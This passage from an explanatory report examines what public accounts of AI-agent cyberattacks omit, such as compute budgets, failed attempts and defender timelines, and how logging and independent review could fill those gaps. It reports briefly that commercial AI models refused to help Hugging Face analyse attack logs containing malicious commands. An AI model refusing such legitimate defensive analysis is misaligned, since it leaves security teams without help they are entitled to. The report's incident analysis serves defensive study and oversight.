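| State of the target before the attack | Little | Little | No |
| What people did | Yes | Partly | Little |
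| Compute budget | Partly | No | No |
| Targets attempted and failures | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| When defenders noticed and responded | Mainly OpenAI's own response | No | No |
| Results of repeated attempts | Partly | No | No |

OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and an explanation of whether the monitor classes the case as an incident or a hazard. This helps people find and count cases but not judge capability, because a guessed password and a newly discovered flaw could receive the same label.

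Incident reports most often omit the compute budget, the number of attempts, the state of the target beforehand and the defenders' timeline. OpenAI says that some agents had far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, and that many other attempts to exploit systems failed. Without totals for tokens and attempts, an outsider can't calculate a success rate or a cost.

Better records of the agent's activity would fill only some of these gaps. Forrester, a research and advisory company, recommends that security teams record the model, prompt, goal, tools, credentials, intermediate decisions, network paths and external effects. These details would help investigators reconstruct the agent's route and identify any human help. The list doesn't include the compute budget, failed attempts on other targets or the defences in place.

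One organisation rarely has all the information. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the agents' records, while Hugging Face knew how its own systems were configured. A joint report could describe both the agents' actions and the state of each system they attacked.

Analysing the evidence can also be difficult. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face examine the attack because the records contained real malicious commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines. According to Forrester, the switch let the company analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

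Publishing a detailed account of a network's weaknesses could help the next attacker, so the owner could show the details to an independent reviewer, who would publish only an estimate of how difficult the hardest step was. The number of attempts and the compute budget are less sensitive, and a developer can usually get both from its own logs.

A reviewer also needs the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026) discloses that its summary of an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publication. Readers need to know about such a condition to judge how independent a review is, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI changed the findings.
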